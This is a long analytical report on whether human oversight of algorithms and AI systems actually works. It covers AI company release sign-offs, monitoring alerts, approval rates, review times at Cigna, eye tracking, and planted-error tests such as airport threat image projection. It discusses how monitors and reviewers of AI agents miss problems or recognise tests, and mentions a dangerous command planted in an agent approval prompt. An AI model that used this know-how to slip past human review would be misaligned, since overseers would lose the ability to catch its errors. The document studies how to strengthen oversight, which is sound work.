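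Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the proposal a promising alternative to the Act's approach.

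One reply is that weak human oversight may still be better than none. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper, agrees that the AI Act rests on problematic assumptions about human judgement but still regards oversight as a necessary safeguard. Even a reviewer who misses most errors can prevent some harm. This is a good reason to keep reviewers for a system already in use, but a weaker reason to introduce a new one, because the agency can avoid the new system's errors by not buying it.

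Human involvement has purposes besides catching errors. A claimant may want to explain their circumstances to someone, or to know who is responsible for the decision. Green's first flaw does not apply to a caseworker whose role is to listen. But an agency that keeps caseworkers for these reasons should not also cite them as proof that the algorithm is safe.

The practical objections are harder to answer. Showing that oversight works requires agreement on which decisions are wrong, and the hiring example shows that this can be hard to reach when the question is fairness. An agency could test reviewers only on clear factual errors, but a good result would then cover only the easier part of their job. The evidence can also go out of date. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors in a trial where errors are common will probably catch a smaller share once errors are rare, and a new version of the algorithm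 may make different kinds of errors. In its checklist, the EDPS asks organisations to re-evaluate their oversight whenever they update the system, which would reduce this problem at some cost.

Demanding proof could also delay useful systems. The Swedish breast screening trial, which included more than 100,000 women, shows that the demand can sometimes be met, but no one could reasonably expect a small town to run a trial that large for a parking permit system. Green's argument is most persuasive for systems that can do serious harm and whose defenders rely on the reviewer to prevent it.

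The evidence since 2021 supports Green's demand for testing more strongly than it supports the general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. People in Yan's experiment refused unrequested actions more than four times as often as Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. Because these results differ so much, legislators and agencies cannot safely assume a refusal rate. Verfassungsblog (2025) warns that the human safeguards in EU technology law often risk providing the appearance of oversight without the substance.

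### Release decisions at AI companies

AI companies have written their own rules for deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release. Under these rules, senior staff judge a report about the model instead of one of its outputs. The table shows the review arrangements in each company's 2025 framework.

| Company and framework | Who decides | On what documents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | The chief executive or someone they designate, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | Reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards |
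| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A capability report and a safeguards report |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | An internal governance body | A safety case, meaning a structured argument that the risks are acceptable |

At OpenAI, the board can reverse the decision. Two of the companies have since changed their rules. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases and now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

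These are sign-offs in the full sense, because a known person or body accepts a stated result. They make it easier to tell later who knew what. An approver may also have weeks to question the staff who wrote a report, whereas a programmer facing an approval prompt has seconds. But the approver depends on the report just as the nurse at UCSF depended on the order. If the tests behind the report missed a dangerous ability, reading it carefully may not help.

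None of the three 2025 frameworks requires a company to test whether its approvers would notice a flawed report. Such a test would be awkward to run on a chief executive who makes only a few release decisions a year. It would be easier to run on the staff who review individual test results, because they handle many more cases.

### Monitoring alerts and outside assessors

Companies also monitor what their models do before release. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. This describes how much activity is monitored, while the quality of human review depends on how many alerts each person receives, how long they have for each one and how many real problems they recognise. Even a monitor that misses few dangerous actions can send people mostly false alarms,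 as in the earlier example of 10,000 agent actions.

Outsiders have begun to get more access to the companies' work. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

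An assessor inside the company could compare the records with the work actually done, as the Copenhagen researchers did with surgical checklists. If the agreed scope allows it, they could ask to see which alerts staff closed and then examine some of those cases. Access alone does not require the company to measure how well its staff detect problems, or the assessor to ask about it.

Auditors may soon have a similar role at more companies. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Reuters reported in December that they have until the end of the year to do this, a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for minimum standards for their internal controls. If the standards require only a review procedure and complete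 records, an auditor could approve a company whose reviewers miss most of the problems put in front of them.

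## What approval rates, review times and eye tracking reveal about attention

Auditors can look at how reviewers behave as well as whether their records are complete. Most companies can already work out how often their reviewers approve and how long they keep each case open. They could also record where reviewers look or ask reviewers to explain their decisions. Each of these measures can expose some kinds of inattentive review, but a reviewer can do well on all of them and still miss bad cases.

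### Approval and override rates

Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and later 97%, but a reviewer who catches every bad case and one who refuses cases at random could both produce rates like these. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 cases are bad and that two reviewers each approve 97%. The first refuses only the 30 bad cases. The second refuses 30 cases at random, and on average about one of those is bad, so about 29 bad cases are approved and 29 sound ones are refused.

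The rate is more informative if the company knows from another source how many cases are bad. If 50 of the 1,000 were bad, a reviewer who refused 30 cases missed at least 20, or 40%, of the bad cases. The detection rate cannot be higher than the share of cases refused divided by the share that are bad. A higher refusal rate does not prove that the reviewer caught the bad cases, because the refused cases may have been good ones.

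*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about using AI to write, defend and test software, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It concludes that an operator who never overrides a fallible machine is not reviewing. That conclusion is safe only over many cases. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who catches half of its errors and never overrides a correct output has a 61% chance of overriding nothing in 100 cases. In 1,000 cases, the chance is less than 1%.

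*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends examining individual cases as well as the rate.

### Were the overrides justified?

Medical researchers have checked individual overrides against patients' records. A 2014 study by Nanji and colleagues covered about 157,000 medication alerts at American outpatient practices. Clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients with poor kidney function, but the researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones.

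Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, assessed both the alerts and the physicians' responses in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 alerts and found only 28 relevant to the patient. They considered 353 of the physicians' responses (92%) appropriate, but the physicians had overridden 15 of the 28 relevant alerts. Overriding every alert unread would have produced 354 appropriate responses, one more than the physicians gave, although the researchers could not classify six of the physicians' responses.

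The hospital's log also undercounted overrides. It recorded 200 of these alerts as overridden and the other 182 as accepted, but the patients' records showed that physicians often withdrew an order after an alert and then entered it again within 48 hours. When Park and colleagues counted these cases as overrides, the total rose to 355 (93%), so at least 155 of the alerts logged as accepted had really been overridden. The 62% override rate that Cha and colleagues calculated from logs at the same hospital is therefore probably too low. The hospital's true rate may still be well below 93%, because Park and colleagues chose 20 kinds of alert that physicians often overrode.

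Case reviews are also limited because experts disagree. The three reviewers in Seoul had an agreement score of 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 on whether the response was appropriate, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their differences by discussion, so a different panel might have reached different totals. Agreement scores like these also tend to be low when nearly all cases fall into one category, as they did here.

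### Review time

A short review time can show that a reviewer could not have read a case. Adults read English at about 240 words a minute, so nobody reads a 1,200-word file in 20 seconds. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the reviewer did read it, because they may have left the file open while doing something else.

The minimum time for an adequate review depends on the task. Airport screeners often take only about six seconds to search an X-ray image (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*). The English breast screening experts sped up from 74 seconds per woman to 55 with no measurable increase in missed cancers.

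Comparing a reviewer's times across cases can help show whether they are reading the files. Someone who reads will usually take longer over a 20-page file than a two-page one. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each is probably not reading the long ones in full, though they may know which page matters.

### 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna

In March 2023, the American investigative newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. Internal documents showed that the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, all the denials would have taken about 100 hours.

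Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checked each test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without seeing the patients' records, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds. In many states, a doctor has to review a claim before an insurer can reject it on medical grounds.

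Cigna disputes the 1.2-second average, but the number of denials also suggests that reviews were brief. According to an internal spreadsheet, one doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If the doctor had worked eight hours every weekday and done nothing else, that would have left an average of less than ten seconds per claim, which may be enough time to compare two codes but not to read a medical record.

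Cigna argues that the doctor needed to compare only two codes. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* describes PxDx as a simple sorting tool for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It says patients had already received the care, their doctors could resubmit a denied claim with a different diagnosis code, and 94% of the claims were paid automatically. In a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing of both sides' positions, Cigna says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

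If the doctor's whole task was to confirm that the software had matched the codes correctly, a few seconds could be enough. The signature would then show only that the codes did not match, and would add no judgement about whether the patient needed the test. The 94% figure does not help settle this, because it measures what the software paid, not what doctors did with the rest.

A low appeal rate would not show that the denials were right. ProPublica found a Cigna document estimating that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that people may stay silent because they don't know how to object or fear the consequences. Former Cigna employees said many patients would rather pay a bill of a few hundred dollars than deal with an appeal.

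Policyholders sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed their claim that Cigna had wrongly denied them benefits but let part of the case proceed (*Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead*, Bloomberg Government, 2025). The remaining claims were that Cigna had breached its duty to act in its members' interests and had broken California's unfair competition law. Another plaintiff left the case on 12 August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two remained.

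Later that month, the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which proposed that the plaintiffs apply by 29 October to represent everyone affected and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. The California court has not yet held a trial on whether the doctors' reviews were adequate; an earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

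### What eye tracking adds

An eye tracker records where a person looks and for how long. If a reviewer never looked near a warning, they almost certainly didn't read it, however long the page was open.

Donnelly and colleagues use eye movements to tell whether a baggage screener who missed a weapon never looked at it or looked at it without recognising it. The distinction matters for training. In one experiment they describe, practice made people much better at recognising a target once they had looked at it, and they glanced less often at harmless objects, but they were no more likely to look at the target. Some of the improvement applied only to the images they had practised on.

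People can look at something without noticing it. In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small lumps that can be a sign of cancer. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, about 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists did not report seeing it, although the eye tracker showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, a failure to notice something unexpected while concentrating on something else.

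Missing a gorilla in a scan may be harmless if the radiologist's task doesn't require noticing it. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. They interpret this as a sign of expertise, because the analysts had learned to ignore details that did not help them match the prints.

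But radiologists also miss unexpected things that matter. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of this research, includes studies in which the unexpected object was a real medical finding. In one, published by Williams and colleagues in 2021, 66% of radiologists searching a chest scan for lung nodules missed a breast mass 9 centimetres across. When the researchers asked other radiologists to look for a wider range of abnormalities, only 3% missed it. A loan officer filling in a form that covers only income could similarly look at a forged signature and not notice it.

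Eye tracking is better at measuring how a system affects attention than at proving that a person understood a case. *Gaze responses to false-positive computer-aided detection prompts during colonoscopy* (2026) studied software that marks possible growths on live video of the bowel. False marks drew the doctor's gaze 49% of the time in recorded procedures and 65% of the time in live ones. Half of the false marks lasted only a fraction of a second, but those that drew the doctor's gaze typically held it for about a second. An override log would not show this distraction, because the doctor may never have acted on the mark.

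*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI coding agents, combined eye tracking with activity records, physiological signals, self-reports and the quality of the result. Its preliminary research had found that no single sign of engagement was reliable. A short exchange with an agent could mean shallow engagement or a well-specified task, and a long one could consist of unthinking requests for corrections.

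### Written reasons and questions about the case

A written reason can show that a reviewer did not examine a case, for example if it gets the facts wrong or appears word for word in 50 different files. A correct and specific reason is some evidence that the reviewer opened the file, but weaker evidence of good judgement. According to ProPublica, Cigna denied a patient coverage for a $350 vitamin D test, and when he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. This reason was specific to the patient, but he could hardly have documented a deficiency without a test, and the disputed test had found one. An outside reviewer later overturned the decision.

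Many companies ask for a reason only when the reviewer disagrees with the system. This makes agreeing easier and leaves auditors with no explanation for the approvals, the decisions they most need to understand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reasons for agreement too and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

Reviewers' written reasons are much weaker evidence that they read the file if AI can draft those reasons. Suppose 90% of reviewers who read a file can give a correct and specific reason, compared with 5% of those who did not. Those who read it are then 18 times as likely to give such a reason. If those who did not read it use a language model, and 85% of its drafts are correct and specific, the ratio falls to about 1.06, so a good reason barely helps to identify who read the file. Fluent drafts can also make it easier to skip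 the review, since *LAAF* notes that reviews become ceremonial sign-offs when the system's output reads well enough.

Questions about the case are harder to answer this way if someone asks them in person after the reviewer has closed the file. A correct answer shows that the reviewer took in the fact in question, but a wrong answer is weaker evidence that they missed it, because someone who carefully reads 50 files a day will forget details of most of them.

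Even an active and well-informed reviewer can look for the wrong thing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident in their checks but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they didn't run the specific tests that would have revealed them and ran generic ones instead. They could probably have explained truthfully and in detail what they had checked.

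### When reviewers are judged by these measures

All these measures become less reliable once reviewers know that their jobs depend on them, an effect often called Goodhart's law. Cigna's other medical reviews show how this can happen with review time. Debby Day, a doctor who worked there for more than 15 years, ruled on requests to pay for treatment, many of which nurses had recommended denying. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Cigna sent more than 70 doctors a monthly spreadsheet comparing their output. It listed a "handle time" for each type of case, such as four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance.

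The spreadsheet also gave each doctor a score. The reporters reproduced 87% of the scores by multiplying each doctor's cases by their handle times and dividing by the hours worked. By this formula, a doctor who spent eight minutes on every four-minute case would score 50%. In 2020, Cigna told Day to reach 70% or risk losing her job. To score 70%, she would have had to spend no more than about 5.7 minutes on each four-minute case.

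Day used the extra time to find mistakes. In one file, a nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck, but the patient had injured a hip and needed the scan. Finding this mistake did not raise Day's score. Day and another former Cigna doctor said the quickest way to raise the score was to paste in the nurse's ready-made reasons for denial, a practice colleagues called "click and close". Day asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but nobody would say.

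Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee and told Rucker and Armstrong that it did not allow doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation. It said that the handle times were averages, that denials took longer than approvals, and that it used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing. Even if the times began as averages, slower doctors who sped up to match them would bring the average down, and each new average would put pressure on more doctors.

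Other targets also distort behaviour. If a company sets a minimum review time, reviewers can leave the page open while they do something else. If it requires them to refuse at least 3% of cases and only 1% are bad, at least two-thirds of the refusals will fall on people who did nothing wrong. Reviewers who know that a camera is tracking their eyes can move them down the page without reading. If the questions used to check their attention never change, they can prepare answers in advance.

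A company can reduce the distortion by using several measures and keeping them out of pay and promotion decisions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists five kinds of evidence that human approval is real: approval time, edit rate, rejection rate, the quality of a sample of reviews, and whether reviewers detect planted errors.

Closer monitoring also reduces reviewers' privacy. Review software already records times and decisions, but an eye tracker needs a sensor pointed at the reviewer's face, and its data may also reveal tiredness or difficulty with reading. *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026), a study of AI assistants that respond to where users look, found that the assistants improved recall but created risks that call for explicit rules and user controls. Monitoring can be harmful even without a camera. Day became depressed under the pressure to work faster and worked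 part time during several months of leave.

To find out whether people notice a warning on a new screen, a company could track the eyes of a few volunteers instead of its whole staff. The volunteers would know they were being watched and might pay more attention than usual. If even they missed the warning, the company would have good reason to redesign the screen.

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
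|---|---|---|
| Approval or override rate | Refusals too few to have caught all the known errors | Random refusals give the same rate as correct ones |
| Expert judgement of past overrides | Whether a sample of decisions was justified | Experts disagree, and overriding everything can score well if most alerts are irrelevant |
| Review time | That a reviewer could not have read the file | An open page may have no reader, and some good reviews are quick |
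| Eye tracking | That a reviewer never looked at the relevant part | People can look straight at a problem without noticing it |
| Written reasons | Copied text or factual mistakes | A language model or a colleague may have written them |
| Questions about the case | Whether the reviewer took in particular facts | Careful readers forget, and knowing the facts does not ensure good judgement |

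## Planted errors: testing whether reviewers notice

An approval log can't show how many bad cases a reviewer missed, because usually nobody knows which cases were bad. A company can estimate how often a reviewer catches errors by hiding known ones in the reviewer's ordinary work. If it hides 20 and the reviewer objects to 14, the measured detection rate is 70%.

Suppose a bank wants to test the loan officers who confirm or reverse an AI system's recommendations. It could do so in five steps:

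1. Choose errors that matter and that the system could plausibly make. Past mistakes are a good source, such as a rejection based on the debts of someone with the same name as the applicant.
2. Build each error into a complete file that looks like any other, and add it to the queue at an unpredictable time. Officers know that the bank runs tests, but not which files are tests.
3. Make sure the decision cannot take effect. The applicant is invented, and the software discards the decision before any letter or payment goes out.
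4. Record whether the officer objects, and also how often the officer objects to sound files.
5. Tell the officer straight afterwards that the file was a test, and point out the error if they missed it.

The bank could instead alter the recommendation on a real application. The officer would have to review the original version afterwards, or the applicant would not get a proper review.

Anthropic planted an error by replacing the text of one approval prompt with a dangerous command. One item on the EDPS checklist is whether organisations regularly introduce artificial anomalies. Platforms that pay people to label data often mix in items with known answers for the same purpose. Airports have planted errors for many years, and researchers have studied the results in detail.

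### Fictional threats in airport X-rays

Airport screeners search X-ray images of baggage for weapons and explosives, which hardly ever appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) write in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that it is used to show screeners threats more often, give them feedback and measure their performance. At the airport they studied, screeners caught 88% of the fictional threats on average.

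*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport completed over four years. The system added a fictional threat to the images of 2.9% of bags. When a screener pressed the button for a suspicious bag, the system immediately indicated whether it had added a threat. If it had, the screener examined the image again without the fictional item, in case the bag also held a real threat. If it had not, staff searched the bag or tested it for traces of explosive.

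The European Union's aviation security rules, as adopted in 2015, forbid any sign that a fictional threat is coming. If a screener misses one, the system must display the threat with a message. It must also store each screener's results for at least 12 months. Screeners who score below a set level must take extra training.

The same rules allow software to clear simple bags without showing them to a screener, but not bags containing a fictional threat. A company that puts an automated filter in front of its reviewers needs a similar exception, or the filter may remove the planted errors before anyone sees them. But the test will then include errors that the filter normally catches, which may be easier to spot, as they seem to have been in Anthropic's experiment. To learn what reviewers add to the filter, the company should separately analyze the results for planted errors that the filter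 would have let through.

### How many planted errors are enough?

A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors may have been lucky or unlucky. A common formula for the range of plausible detection rates, the Wilson interval, is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of planted errors caught, n is the number planted, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 20, the interval runs from 48.1% to 85.5%, so the reviewer may be missing anywhere from about one in seven such errors to about half.

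Suppose the bank wants to distinguish officers who catch 90% of errors from those who catch 70%, and sets a pass mark between those rates. The table shows how often the bank would misjudge each kind of officer.

| Planted errors | Pass mark | Officers who catch 90% but fail | Officers who catch 70% but pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 26% | 15% |
| 20 | 17 | 13% | 11% |
| 40 | 33 | 4% | 6% |

About 40 planted errors are enough to keep both kinds of mistake near 5%. Comparing two officers takes more, because both scores are uncertain. The bank would need about 60 errors per officer to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between scores of 70% and 90%.

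An officer who reviews 50 files a day, including one with a planted error, would take two months to complete 40 tests. A team of 20 such officers would complete 40 tests between them in two days, so a company can measure a team's average detection rate much sooner than any one person's. However, the average can be good even if one member approves everything without reading it.

A few planted errors are enough to identify a reviewer who misses nearly all of them. Someone who catches 70% of planted errors would miss five in a row only about one time in 400, so five misses out of five are strong evidence that a reviewer's catch rate for errors of that kind is well below 70%.

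The number of planted errors caught does not by itself show that a reviewer can tell faulty files from sound ones, since a reviewer who rejected 70% of all files at random would be expected to catch 14 of 20. The sensitivity index d′ accounts for this by comparing the rejection rates for faulty and sound files. For a reviewer who caught 70% of the errors, d′ would be about 2.9 if they rejected 1% of sound files, about 1.0 if they rejected 30%, and zero if they rejected 70%.

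Counting false alarms requires files that the company knows to be sound. An objection to an ordinary file may be correct, so someone has to investigate it before calling it a false alarm. Buser and colleagues could not calculate false alarm rates because the airport's system kept only totals of rejected bags, and screeners had rejected many of those for good reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid. Some systems insert a complete image of a bag instead of adding a threat to the image of a passenger's bag. These systems can also insert images of bags known to be harmless, so any rejection of one is a false alarm.

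Ranking individual screeners took far more than 40 tests, because they differed from each other by much less than 20 percentage points. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people instead of luck. If a set of tests has reliability r, a set k times as long should have a reliability of:

kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

This formula fitted the airport data well. On average, screeners needed 125 planted images to reach a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. The researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. The officer with one planted error a day would take most of a year to reach 214.

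Screeners' detection rates rose over the four years, and telling the screeners apart then took more images. By the last six months, a reliability of 0.9 required 728 images, more than any screener had seen. The screeners may have become more skilled, but they may also have come to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing easy images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

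### Do planted errors help people find real ones?

If 1% of cases are bad, adding two planted errors for every 100 ordinary cases raises the share of bad cases to about 3%. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so the test itself may improve reviewing.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (January 2026) supports this, at least for students looking for letters. In its first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among L shapes in 250 ordinary images, 10% of which contained a T. They found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 extra images with feedback, whether the extra images were grouped together or scattered through the task. False alarms stayed below about 2%.

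Planting targets of one kind helped people find more ordinary targets of that kind, but not clearly of other kinds. In the second experiment, students looked for both T and O. When every planted target was a T, they found more of the ordinary Ts but no more of the Os, and the reverse was true when every planted target was an O. In another experiment, one letter made up 80% of the planted targets. Detection of that letter in ordinary images rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

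Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often, but did not examine more shapes before giving up. This suggests that planting mainly changed where they looked, which would explain why it did little to help them find targets that looked different.

Students also improved when the planted images came without feedback. The researchers conclude that planted targets work mainly by making that kind of target seem more common. They still recommend feedback, because people who miss a planted target don't otherwise learn that it was there, and students without feedback missed about 30% of the planted targets.

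This is compatible with the finding that the low-prevalence effect is larger when people get feedback on every case, because that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, whereas feedback on a planted error always confirms that there was something. In the letter experiments, students got no feedback on ordinary images, so nothing kept reminding them how rare the targets were.

*False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012) suggests another explanation, that people aim for equal numbers of misses and false alarms. With 20 bad cases among 1,000, a reviewer who makes ten mistakes of each kind has missed half of the bad cases but wrongly rejected only about 1% of the sound ones. Feedback that makes reviewers more aware of their misses gives them a reason to object more readily. The experiment used false feedback to do this, but planted errors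 make it possible with true feedback.

Objecting more readily does not always help. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested inserted cases against double reading, in which two people examine each image and a third settles any disagreement. The participants were mostly students viewing simulated images. In the double-reading condition, 4% of images contained a target. In the other condition, one person examined each ordinary image first, and the time saved was spent on extra images that always contained a target. These raised the overall share with a target to 44%, which takes about 71 extra images for every 100 ordinary ones.

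Inserted cases probably raised the detection rate when the targets were letters, but the evidence that they improved sensitivity was weak. The second experiment used fuzzy discs that resembled tumours and were harder to tell from the background. Participants again found more targets, but their false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%, and their sensitivity was no better than with double reading. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial.

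Only 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment, so a modest difference in sensitivity could easily have gone undetected. The comparison also does not show whether inserted cases would help a reader who already works alone. The rate of insertion was also much higher than the 2.9% of bags at the European airport.

The studies probably disagree partly because their tasks differed. A student who looks directly at a T can easily tell it from an L, so most of the benefit comes from looking in the right place, with few added false alarms. A fuzzy disc can still be mistaken for background after a careful look. Planted errors may therefore help a programmer who would recognise a dangerous command but tends to skim. They are less likely to help a loan officer with a borderline application, who may just reject more recommendations that are sound. Even that could be worthwhile if a miss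 does much more harm than a false alarm.

Evidence from working airports is limited. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which airports with threat image projection had higher detection rates than airports without it, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. Airports that adopted the system may also have had better training or equipment.

### Good routine scores and failed covert tests

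Screeners' scores on planted images may not predict how well they detect actual weapons. Airports can check this with covert tests, in which undercover testers try to carry real or simulated weapons through security.

Buser and colleagues compared screeners' routine scores on planted images with their results in 1,184 covert tests of bags. Screeners whose routine scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught only 79% of the covert items on average, less than their routine scores suggested. A screener who catches 90% of planted images will therefore probably catch a smaller share of real threats.

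The difficulty of the covert test mattered more than the screener's score. The odds of catching an item in the hardest category were about one-eighth of those in the easiest. The airport's staff reassessed the difficulty after each test, when they knew the result, which may have exaggerated the gap. Even so, a detection rate depends on the errors chosen as well as on the reviewer, so a company can make its reviewers look excellent by planting obvious errors.

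The best-known covert tests took place in the United States. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* that testers got mock explosives or banned weapons past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The result was leaked, and the full findings remained secret. Screeners caught 3 of the 70 attempts, a detection rate of 4%, with a 95% interval from about 1.5% to 12%.

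This figure can't be compared directly with the 88% for planted images at a European airport, because the American tests covered the whole checkpoint. In one test, a tester set off a metal detector, and staff did a pat-down but missed a fake explosive taped to the tester's back. Planted X-ray images don't test pat-downs, so they would not have revealed this weakness.

The testers' skill is a poor explanation for the 2015 result. According to testimony from the DHS Office of Inspector General, the watchdog for the parent department of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the office's own auditors carried out the tests at eight airports without any special knowledge or training. In 2013, the head of the TSA, which runs American airport screening, had told Congress that the agency's undercover testers could hide items better than the best terrorists. The Inspector General called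 the 2015 results "disappointing and troubling".

The TSA also had local staff run covert tests of its screeners. In 2016, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that screeners had performed worse when a contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports. GAO investigated why, and found that officials at seven of the ten airports it contacted had trouble finding testers whom the screeners would not recognise.

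GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared tests of airport screeners run by local TSA staff with tests run by headquarters staff over three six-month periods. In all three, headquarters staff found lower detection rates at checkpoints, and the gap exceeded TSA's own limit for reliable results. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said that colleagues often knew about a test because the testers kept using the same bag.

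Reviewers of AI output could pick up similar clues, such as test files that arrive on Monday mornings, come from one account or have no earlier correspondence. If a reviewer recognises a third of planted errors as tests and catches all of those, but catches only 60% of the rest, the measured detection rate will be 73%.

Testing is also of little use if nobody acts on the results. Between 2015 and September 2018, the TSA's inspection office submitted nine weaknesses to a process for fixing them, and GAO found that the agency had formally resolved none of them. Zenko argues in *How Not to Red Team* that ignoring a covert test's results can be far worse than never running the test. GAO also reports that the TSA introduced a new testing method in March 2020, after concluding that its existing results were too unreliable for national analysis.

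Threat image projection was neglected too. GAO found that almost 14% of American airports reported no results from it in fiscal year 2013. Some had switched it off because it did not work with new X-ray machines, and others had older machines that required staff to upload the data by hand. A company could likewise have a written policy on planting errors even though no reviewer has seen a planted error for months.

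To guard against this, a company could have someone outside the review team choose and place some of the errors. That person should also confirm that the tests reached reviewers and report results to a manager who can change the workload or the software.

### Objections to planting errors

Planting errors at a low rate adds little reading time. One planted file among 50 adds 2% to an officer's work. Making good errors takes more work. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied had about 1,000 fictional threat images for each of its two types of X-ray machine, and replaced at least a tenth of them every year. A language model can draft errors with little effort, but an expert has to check them, because a reviewer who correctly approves a supposed error that is actually sound would be marked as having missed it.

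Unrealistic errors are easy to recognise. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to judge 600 images with fictional threats. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic in some way, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lying on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. They judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the system had added the threat to loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it had added the threat to a bag. They had just had an hour's introduction to such flaws, so they may have noticed more than they would at work. When asked only whether an image looked artificial, they said yes for 14%.

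Screeners who learn the signs of a planted image may start looking for flaws in the image instead of weapons. A code reviewer could also learn that planted bugs are always in short, tidy functions. It would help to copy planted errors from real incidents and to retire each one after a few uses.

A planted error could also take effect. A fictional gun exists only on a screen, and Anthropic's planted command was only text, but a planted bug in real code could reach customers if the reviewer approves it and the software fails to remove it. Suppose a company plants 5,000 bugs a year, reviewers miss 30%, and the removal step fails once in 1,000 times. One or two bugs would reach customers every year. The company could avoid this by having reviewers work on a copy that cannot be released, though they must not be able to tell it is a copy. It should never plant errors in a live system where even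 one taking effect would be disastrous.

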